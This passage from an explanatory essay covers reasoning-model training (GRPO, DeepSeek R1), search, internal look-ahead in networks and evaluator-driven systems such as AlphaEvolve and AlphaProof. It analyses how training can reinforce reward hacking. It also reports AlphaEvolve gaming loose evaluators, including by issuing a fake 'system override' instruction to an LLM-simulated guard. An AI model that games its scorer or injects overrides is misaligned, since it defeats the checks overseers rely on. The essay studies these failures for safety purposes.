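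$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \Big[ \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_i \Big], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}.$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function stops the optimizer from moving too far based on one group. When $\varepsilon$ is 10, as in the first stage of R1's training, making a good answer more likely brings no further gain once it is 11 times as likely as before. The last term penalizes the model for diverging from a reference copy.

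Suppose the model writes four answers to an algebra problem. All four begin by squaring both sides of the equation, two check the result by substituting it back, and only one is correct.

| Answer | Checks its result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 1.73 |
| 2 | Yes | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | No | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | No | 0 | −0.58 |

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training makes every step of answer 1 more likely and every step of the others less likely, including any good steps in answer 2. This is the crude credit assignment that worried the proponent. But the group provides more information than any single answer. Summed over the four answers, checking gets 1.73 − 0.58 = 1.15, not checking gets −1.15, and the opening step they all share gets zero. DeepSeek used 16 answers per question and 32 questions per training step, or about 5.3 million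 answers over 10,400 steps, which is enough for many accidental associations to average out.

GRPO has no learned critic. Guo and colleagues explain that a critic would have to predict from a half-written answer whether the finished one will be right, which is especially hard when the model may later notice a mistake and change course. They compared GRPO with an older method that does train a critic. The older method did considerably worse at its usual setting and came close to GRPO only after they tuned it. The tuned version relies less on the critic because it scores each step by the final reward instead of by the critic's later predictions.

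R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Policy gradient can evidently produce impressive results despite poor credit assignment. The sceptic had suggested that even plain versions of policy gradient might do well if the network's actions included mental ones. R1-Zero's actions do, since each token of its reasoning is an action that affects only what the model writes next.

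The result supports the sceptic less strongly if the claim is that policy gradient *alone* is enough. If all the answers in a group are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem, so the method needs a starting model that already succeeds some of the time. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and these models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve.

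The starting model might also have learned reasoning habits from other AI systems, since Guo and colleagues acknowledge that its training text included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. So they ran a similar experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model released before the first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version its developers had trained to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning can thus produce reasoning that the model did not copy from an earlier reasoning model, though it still builds on what the model learned from text.

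### DeepSeek's attempts at search

DeepSeek also tried to train a reasoning model with Monte Carlo tree search, following AlphaGo. The researchers had the model divide its answers into steps, so that a search guided by a value network could explore different continuations of each step. They then trained both the model and the value network on the answers the search found, and repeated the cycle.

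Guo and colleagues give two reasons why this did not scale. First, text has far more possible continuations than chess. A chess player has about 30 legal moves each turn, which makes roughly $10^{15}$ sequences of ten moves, while a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ sequences of ten tokens. They limited how far the search could extend each branch, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. Second, the value network guides every step of the search and is hard to train well, so they could not reproduce the cycle of improvement that worked in Go.

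The second reason is probably more basic. AlphaGo Zero could search effectively despite the number of continuations in Go because it had a good policy and value network to guide its search. An unfinished piece of reasoning is harder to judge than a Go position, partly because a later step can repair an earlier mistake.

DeepSeek had similar trouble with *process reward models*, which score each step of an answer instead of only the result. It is hard to define a step and harder to decide whether one is correct. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and human labels are too expensive at scale. Guo and colleagues also write that using a learned process reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, where the system being trained exploits the scorer's mistakes to get high rewards. They found these models useful for ranking finished answers, but not useful enough in large-scale training to justify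 the extra computation.

They caution that either approach might still produce good reasoning models, despite their own failures. Tree search did improve answers when they used it with a model that was already trained and a ready-made value network. *DeepSearch* (2025) later built tree search into the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which averaged 62.95% on six mathematics benchmarks. The DeepSeek model it was derived from averaged 49.46%. That gain reflects all the training between the two models, so it doesn't measure the contribution of the search alone. But the result does show that tree search and reinforcement learning can work together on a small model when a program can check the answers.

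### Searching in writing and in parallel

A model without a search program can still search by writing out its attempts. R1-Zero often tries an approach, rejects it as wrong and starts again. Guo and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" in its reasoning and found that they became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" hardly appeared until about 8,000 training steps, after which it became common.

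Counts of words like "wait" are weak evidence, because a model can write them without reconsidering anything. The amount of reasoning is somewhat better evidence. On problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, the finished R1 wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens of reasoning for easy problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest, though some of the extra length may only reflect that harder problems have longer solutions. R1 solved 61.8% of the problems, while GPT-4o, which answered without extended reasoning, solved 24.7%.

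R1-Zero resembles exhaustive search in that it generates alternatives and rejects some of them, but it considers only a few, one after another, and can use what it learns from a failed attempt to shape the next. Like the policy the sceptic described, it has no separate evaluator of plans. It has nevertheless learned to evaluate plans itself, by judging whether a line of reasoning is working.

Another way to search is to have the model answer the same question many times. When R1 answers each AIME question 64 times and a program takes the most common answer, accuracy rises from 79.8% to 86.7%. At least one of the 64 answers is correct for 90% of the questions. The AIME has 30 questions a year, so a perfect evaluator choosing among the 64 answers would get only one more question right than the vote.

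A vote is also less vulnerable to rare errors than best-of-n. If an evaluator wrongly gives the top score to one answer in a thousand, best-of-64 will choose such an answer about 6% of the time. A vote will almost never choose it, because it would have to appear more often than any other answer. But a vote repeats any mistake that the model makes most of the time. With GPT-4o, a vote among 64 answers raised accuracy on the AIME only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Independent attempts cannot build on one another, so they did not replace the ability to notice a mistake and go back.

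### Look-ahead inside the network

A network might also look ahead before it produces any output. Its calculations are hard to read, but researchers can alter them and see whether its choice changes.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether the policy network of Leela Chess Zero looks ahead when its search program is switched off. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. Each has one winning line, in which the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the player's second move while choosing the first.

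Leela's network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues changed the best move in each position by making a small alteration, such as adding or removing a piece. They ran the network on the altered position, then copied its numbers for a single square into a run on the original position and let that run continue. When they did this in a middle layer for the square where the player's *second* move would land, the correct first move became much less likely. If its probability had been 50%, the average effect would have reduced it to 13%. Among squares not involved in the alteration or the player's two moves, copying the numbers for even the most influential one would have reduced it only to about 37%.

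Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first one. Setting the strength of this connection to zero, a change to one number out of about 1.5 million of its kind, would have cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. The choice of puzzles favours look-ahead, and they don't claim that the network uses it in every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) finds signs of look-ahead up to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, and evidence that the network considers more than one line.

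Looking ahead doesn't always determine what the network plays. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines 8,648 puzzles in which the middle layers favour the winning move but the network plays a different one. The winning move usually involves a sacrifice, and the network tends to play something quieter instead. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's own value output rates the position after the winning move higher than the one after the move it chose. When the researchers weakened the later layers' preference for safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This is direct evidence for the sceptic's claim that an actor need not choose whatever its critic rates highest. In these puzzles, however, the critic was right, so the actor played worse by choosing differently.

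Leela's network learned from games played with a search program, so it might have learned to look ahead by imitating that program. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without being given a world model or a planning program to use or imitate. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Like the STRIPS planning problems discussed earlier, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete.

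Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the agent's plans from its internal state. For each square, the classifiers predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. They did far better than classifiers that saw only the board. The decoded plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with several parts developing at once. In one example, the agent first planned a short route, found it blocked and replaced it with a longer one. As a causal test, the researchers wrote different plans into its internal state and could steer what it did.

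In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of how a Sokoban-playing network plans. Some of its activations represent the direction in which a box on a given square will move. Its learned weights extend these paths one square at a time, using the change in position that each push would cause. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, which lets a different path form. The network builds and repairs a plan without listing complete plans and comparing their scores.

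Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in a language model when they traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one example from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, the model had to write a line that rhymed with one ending in "grab it". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the researchers found that a feature for words rhyming with "it" was active at the start of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". They had guessed instead that the model wrote word by word without much forethought. The line ended in "habit" when they suppressed the model's representation of "rabbit", and in "jaguar" when they suppressed the rhyming feature.

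The model had therefore chosen an endpoint before writing the words that led to it, and had at least one alternative. This resembles planning with a subgoal more than comparing complete lines, since the experiment gives no sign that the model composed several versions and scored them. The proponent's view that language models have no planner is hard to defend, but the planning found so far inside networks covers a few alternatives over short distances.

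### What a capable agent has to know

These experiments show that particular networks learned to predict the results of their actions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict the results of its actions. They assume that the world has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of each action's outcomes do not change over time. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

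The proof reads the world model off the agent's choices. Suppose a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. The agent may choose between two goals: to pull the lever 100 times and see the door open more than 50 times, or to pull it 100 times and see it open 50 times or fewer. A competent agent will commit itself to the likelier outcome. If the experimenter repeats the offer with other numbers in place of 50 and the agent changes its choice at around 60, the door opens about 60% of the time. In general, if the true probability of a result is $P$, the experimenter can recover an estimate $\hat P$ with an error of at most

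$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If an agent handles goals with 101 subgoals and succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, the error for an event with a probability of one half is at most 0.1. For an event with a probability of one in 10,000, the error could be as large as 0.002, which is 20 times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be competent in this sense and know almost nothing about rare events, including any that an exploit might depend on.

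The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act optimally without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. The original theorem also doesn't cover agents that cannot see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses that case.

Richens and colleagues note that the theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Suppose an agent looked up its actions in a table that listed the best action for every goal and situation. This agent would meet the theorem's conditions, and an experimenter could recover the world model from its choices, but it would never search. Such a table would be impossibly large for a rich environment, which is a reason to expect real agents to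 compute some of their choices as they go. However, this reason depends on storage limits, which the theorem does not address.

The theorem doesn't require an evaluator either, and a generally competent agent could apply its world model to only a handful of plans.

### Whether a policy learns to exploit its evaluator

The sceptic argued that a policy won't seek out its evaluator's errors if it never encountered them in training. DeepSeek's researchers assumed that a policy will exploit any errors it does encounter. For mathematics, coding and logic problems, they used fixed rules instead of learned reward models because they had seen learned ones lead to reward hacking in large-scale training.

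Fixed rules can also reward the wrong thing. A model that guesses on a question with four options will be right a quarter of the time, and a program can pass every test and still be wrong. For programming problems that had no public tests, DeepSeek had a language model write candidate tests, used correct programs to remove faulty ones, and selected those that caught known wrong programs. Tests chosen this way are good at catching the kinds of mistake people had already made, but they are less likely to catch a program that is wrong in a new way.

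For requests such as writing, where no rule can identify a good answer, DeepSeek did use a learned reward model. It trained the model on 66,000 pairs of answers that another language model had compared, balancing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model would not simply favour long ones. DeepSeek used learned preferences only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. In one reported example, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

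That run shows that a higher reward did not mean a better model overall. It is weaker evidence that the model had found specific errors in the reward model, because training on helpfulness might have reduced some programming skill even if the reward model had judged helpfulness perfectly. A direct test would be to have people judge whether the later answers were more helpful.

Unlike the temperature rule in the Liemond example, GRPO limits the effect of a single huge error, because its formula divides by the spread of the rewards in a group. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 uses an exploit and gets a reward of 1,000, while the other 15 get 1. Its advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, and would be the same if its reward were 10. This suggests that which exploits training reinforces depends more on how often they turn up than on how much the evaluator overrates them.

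An exploit's advantage also depends on the other answers in the group. With a right-or-wrong reward, an exploit that succeeds when the other 15 answers fail has an advantage of 3.9. If seven honest answers also succeed, the advantage is 1, and if all 16 answers succeed, it is zero. A model therefore learns an exploit fastest on problems it cannot yet solve honestly.

Large-scale training makes a policy more likely to encounter an exploit at least once. A model that stumbles on a certain exploit in one answer out of a million has a 99.5% chance of finding it at least once in 5.3 million answers. One success would change the model only slightly, and the exploit might not come up again. If the rate were one in 10,000, the exploit would come up about 530 times, and each success would make the next more likely. A model that tries another approach whenever one fails may also find exploits more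 often than a model that answers straight away.

The penalty for diverging from a reference model gave limited protection against exploits in R1-Zero's training. Its weight $\beta$ was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. If an exploit had become somewhat more common by the time of a replacement, the new reference would also have used it more often, and the penalty would no longer have discouraged that increase.

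### Exploits that never came up in training

Both sides of the 2023 dispute can accept DeepSeek's account of reward hacking. The reward model scored answers while the policy learned, so any exploit the policy picked up had earned a reward. The sides disagree about what a model will do when it meets a new flaw after training. The sceptic expects it to keep doing what training rewarded, such as solving the problem, while the proponent expects a capable model to work out the exploit for itself.

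In the same thread, another participant offered GPT-3 as evidence for the sceptic's side. It had been trained heavily to reduce its errors in predicting text, but if asked to choose its own training text, it would not pick whatever was easiest to predict. The example is less reassuring for reasoning models, because GPT-3's predictions never affected which text came next in its training, so it had no chance to learn that influencing the text would help. A reasoning model's answers do determine its reward, and if exploits succeed on many different problems, training may reinforce a general habit of working out what the scorer checks.

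Such a habit makes it hard to tell which side a new exploit supports. Suppose a coding model has learned in training to write programs that recognize the test inputs and return the expected outputs. After training, it is given a different kind of test and edits the file of expected results. The proponent would point out that the model was never rewarded for that particular trick. But it was rewarded for passing tests without solving the problem, so the sceptic could say that it has only generalized from those rewards.

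An experiment could separate the two explanations by training two copies of a model on the same problems. The first copy would be trained on tests with known flaws. The second would be trained on tests without those flaws, and people would check its rewarded answers for exploits the designers had missed. Both copies would then get a new kind of flawed test. If only the first copy exploited it, the habit would have come from rewarded exploits, and designers could prevent much of the problem by fixing the training tests. If the second copy exploited it about as often, the model would be finding flaws in tests through its general ability to plan, and the tests used after training would have to withstand that ability.

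## Search scored by programs and proof checkers

DeepSeek gave up on tree search partly because it had no reliable way to judge unfinished reasoning. Large searches have worked much better on problems where a program can judge the finished answer exactly or almost exactly.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system announced in 2025, searches for computer programs. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program and an evaluator, which is usually another program. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

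1. It picks some of the best programs so far and shows them to a language model.
2. The language model writes changed versions of them.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores the result.
4. The programs with the highest scores join the pool, where the language model may change them again.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried this with AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer to most of them and improved on several. One problem is to choose as many points as possible from a 64×64 grid so that no three form a triangle with two equal sides. There are about $10^{1233}$ ways to choose points, but a program can check a choice of 112 points by testing about 228,000 triples. Earlier researchers had found 110 points and spent months looking for 112. AlphaEvolve found 112 in a few days,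 after the team advised it to look for nearly symmetrical patterns with most points near the edge.

Most of the programs that AlphaEvolve wrote for these problems were search methods. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far, and could try millions of candidates. A thousand programs written by the language model could therefore test more than a billion candidates.

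AlphaEvolve comes close to a design that Turner and Baker wanted researchers to abandon, in which one part proposes plans only to get a high score. Its evaluator therefore has to be robust to proposals that exploit its errors.

### Loose evaluators

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited flaws in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. In one case, the task was to find the smallest share of all possible triangles that a network of linked points can contain, given its share of all possible links. The answer is a known curve, and the team wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover it. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks at a time. The evaluator plotted each network's share of triangles against its share of links, joined the dots with straight lines, and measured the area underneath. A smaller area earned a better score.

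AlphaEvolve soon reached an area smaller than the one under the true curve, which should have been impossible. The true curve bulges upwards between certain points, so a straight line between them passes below it. AlphaEvolve had placed its networks where the straight lines cut off the most area. For example, a network with half of all possible links can be free of triangles, and one with two thirds of them can have as few as 22.2% of all possible triangles. Halfway between, the straight line gives 11.1%, but any large network with that share of links has at least 11.9%.

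The team repaired the evaluator by making it use the worst case for the gaps between dots. Removing links never creates triangles, and adding 1% of all links adds at most 3% of all triangles. These two facts give an upper limit on the curve between any two dots, and the new evaluator measured the area under that limit. AlphaEvolve then converged on the correct curve.

In the example, the new evaluator gives 22.2% at the halfway point, which is about 10 percentage points too high, whereas the old one was less than one point too low. The new evaluator is less accurate there but much safer, because its errors only make plans look worse than they are. An evaluator can therefore withstand a heavy search without being exact, as long as it never overrates a plan.

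Rounding and other numerical approximations can also create loopholes. In the project's first experiment, AlphaEvolve could propose any mathematical function, and the evaluator estimated certain areas under it numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a wildly irregular function whose areas were estimated wrongly, which gave it an impossibly high score. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only functions made of flat steps of fixed width, because a program can calculate the areas under them without estimating.

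Another remedy is to search with a fast, approximate evaluator and check the best result with an exact one. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) does this for a bound on how quickly a computer can multiply large matrices. After the search, a separate program converts the solution to exact fractions and replaces each logarithm with a fraction rounded so that it can't make the bound look better than it is. The exact check prevents a false result, but if the fast evaluator is too loose, the search may produce only answers that fail the check.

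Evaluators that contain language models are much easier to fool. Georgiev and colleagues set AlphaEvolve a puzzle with three guards and three doors, which hid $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about the first door. A cheap language model played the guards, and the score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements. AlphaEvolve found questions that would always win $110 if the guards followed their rules, but they averaged only $83 because the cheap model made mistakes. Clearer wording raised this to $94. The language model that wrote AlphaEvolve's programs then suggested attacking the simulation instead of solving the puzzle. The final version announced a fake "system override" and ordered the guard to tell the truth, which won $110 every time.

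The sceptic in the forum dispute doubted that an agent would look for such a trick. Here a language model deliberately proposed one after honest rewording stopped helping. But its only task was to raise the score, so it resembles evaluation-child more than an agent that cares about solving puzzles.

### Proof checkers and AlphaProof

A proof checker takes a theorem and its proof, written in a formal language such as Lean, and accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. A search therefore gains nothing by making a bad proof look convincing. A bug in the checker could still let an invalid proof through, so Lean leaves the final check to a small core program that people can inspect.

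*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents AlphaProof, which learned to find Lean proofs by a method modelled on the game program AlphaZero. The board position becomes a list of statements still to prove, called goals, and a move becomes one step of a proof. For example, if the goal is to show that $n^2+n$ is even for every whole number $n$, one possible step splits it into two goals, one for even $n$ and one for odd $n$. Another rewrites $n^2+n$ as $n(n+1)$. Lean carries out each step and returns the remaining goals, or an error message if the step is invalid.

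As in AlphaZero, a neural network guides the search towards the branches that look best. If a step leaves two goals, the search has to prove both. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

Lean removes two of the obstacles that DeepSeek met, because it defines what counts as a step and detects invalid steps immediately. The network's estimate of how close an unfinished proof is to completion can still be wrong, but that only wastes time. Such errors lost KataGo games because it had to choose a move before the result was certain, whereas AlphaProof can keep searching until Lean accepts a proof.

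Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. That was enough for a silver medal, but the programs took several days of computation, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), while contestants have nine hours.

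### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. If someone translates the theorem into Lean and forgets to require that the numbers be positive, the formal statement is false, because $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$. A search would find this counterexample almost at once, and Lean would accept the disproof.

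AlphaProof needed far more training problems than people had written in Lean. According to DAIR.AI's summary of the AlphaProof paper, a language model turned about a million problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, succeeding on the first attempt 60% of the time. Translation errors do little harm in training, because AlphaProof still gets practice from proving a statement that differs from the original problem. People translated the olympiad problems by hand.

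Automatic translation is riskier when the result matters. Suppose a system translates 1,000 open problems and gets 600 right. It then proves 1% of the correct statements (6) and 20% of the wrong ones (80), because a mistake often makes a problem easy. Then 93% of its proofs are of the wrong statement, even though Lean checked every proof correctly. A person can catch these errors by reading each statement the system proves. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, but it takes someone who understands both the problem and Lean.

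AlphaEvolve's users face the same difficulty. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) leaves mathematicians to design scores that reflect the mathematics they have in mind. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a way to tile square grids of every size but tested only sizes that are perfect squares, such as 36. It found programs that were optimal for all those sizes, but one the team examined further did not reliably find the best tiling for other sizes.

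### The results of late 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to hard problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many of the proofs also come as Lean code that a computer can check, and the company plans to add more.

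OpenAI has disclosed only part of how much search lay behind these results:

- The model received about 4,000 problems, and most results came from one fixed procedure, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports.
- The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, adds that nearly all of them came from a single agent responding to a single prompt.
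- The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, by OpenAI's own estimate.
- The company published neither the prompts nor the model's name, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes.
- OpenAI's announcement does not state how many attempts the model made at each problem, or whether it wrote several proofs and kept the best.

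A single agent with a single prompt sounds more like R1's written reasoning than AlphaProof's tree search, but three hours of computing could also allow many parallel attempts. The manuscripts therefore show that the model can find proofs, but not how many candidates it considered first. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, announced in September, used far more computation. The Indian Express describes a large swarm of agents and a reported cost of millions of dollars.

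Selection matters more for the papers without proof code. Suppose a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the rest. A reader fooled by all the wrong proofs would accept 374 proofs, including 74 wrong ones, while a proof checker would accept only the 300 correct ones. OpenAI has acknowledged that some results without Lean versions may contain errors. It has promised to fix them quickly and keep the earlier versions public, according to The Free Press Journal.

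### Which goals have such an evaluator

Heavy search can work when the evaluator is exact, or when it sometimes rejects good candidates but never accepts bad ones. Some practical goals have evaluators that come close to this, but most do not.

| Goal | Available evaluator | What a search could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a stated theorem | Proof checker | A statement that doesn't say what people meant |
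| Find the factors of a large number | Multiplication | Almost nothing |
| Make a program faster | Timer and tests | Cases that the tests leave out |
| Design a new drug | Predictions, then clinical trials | Errors in the predictions, and harms that the trials miss |
| Give good advice | People's opinions, or a model of them | Whatever sounds better than it is |

Engineers can often measure goals such as speed and savings directly, but they cannot test every situation in which the software will run. They have used AlphaEvolve to speed up encryption software, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that only correct, high-scoring programs return to the pool of candidates. Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* reports that AlphaEvolve also found a way to save 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

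Turning even a measurable goal into a good score may take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. By contrast, Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours for a typical mathematical problem.

Mathematics has a further advantage because the search is over results themselves, such as proofs or sets of grid points. The evaluator can examine them directly, without a world model. An agent that compares plans to make diamonds has to predict what each plan would produce. Even if the agent can recognize diamonds perfectly, a wide search may find a plan that works only in its world model.

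An agent can sometimes get around this by using predictions to search for plans and then testing the best few in reality, as engineers run new code on a test machine. This works when a trial requires few resources, reveals failure quickly and does no lasting damage. Trials of many important plans, such as a change to a country's pension system, meet none of these conditions.
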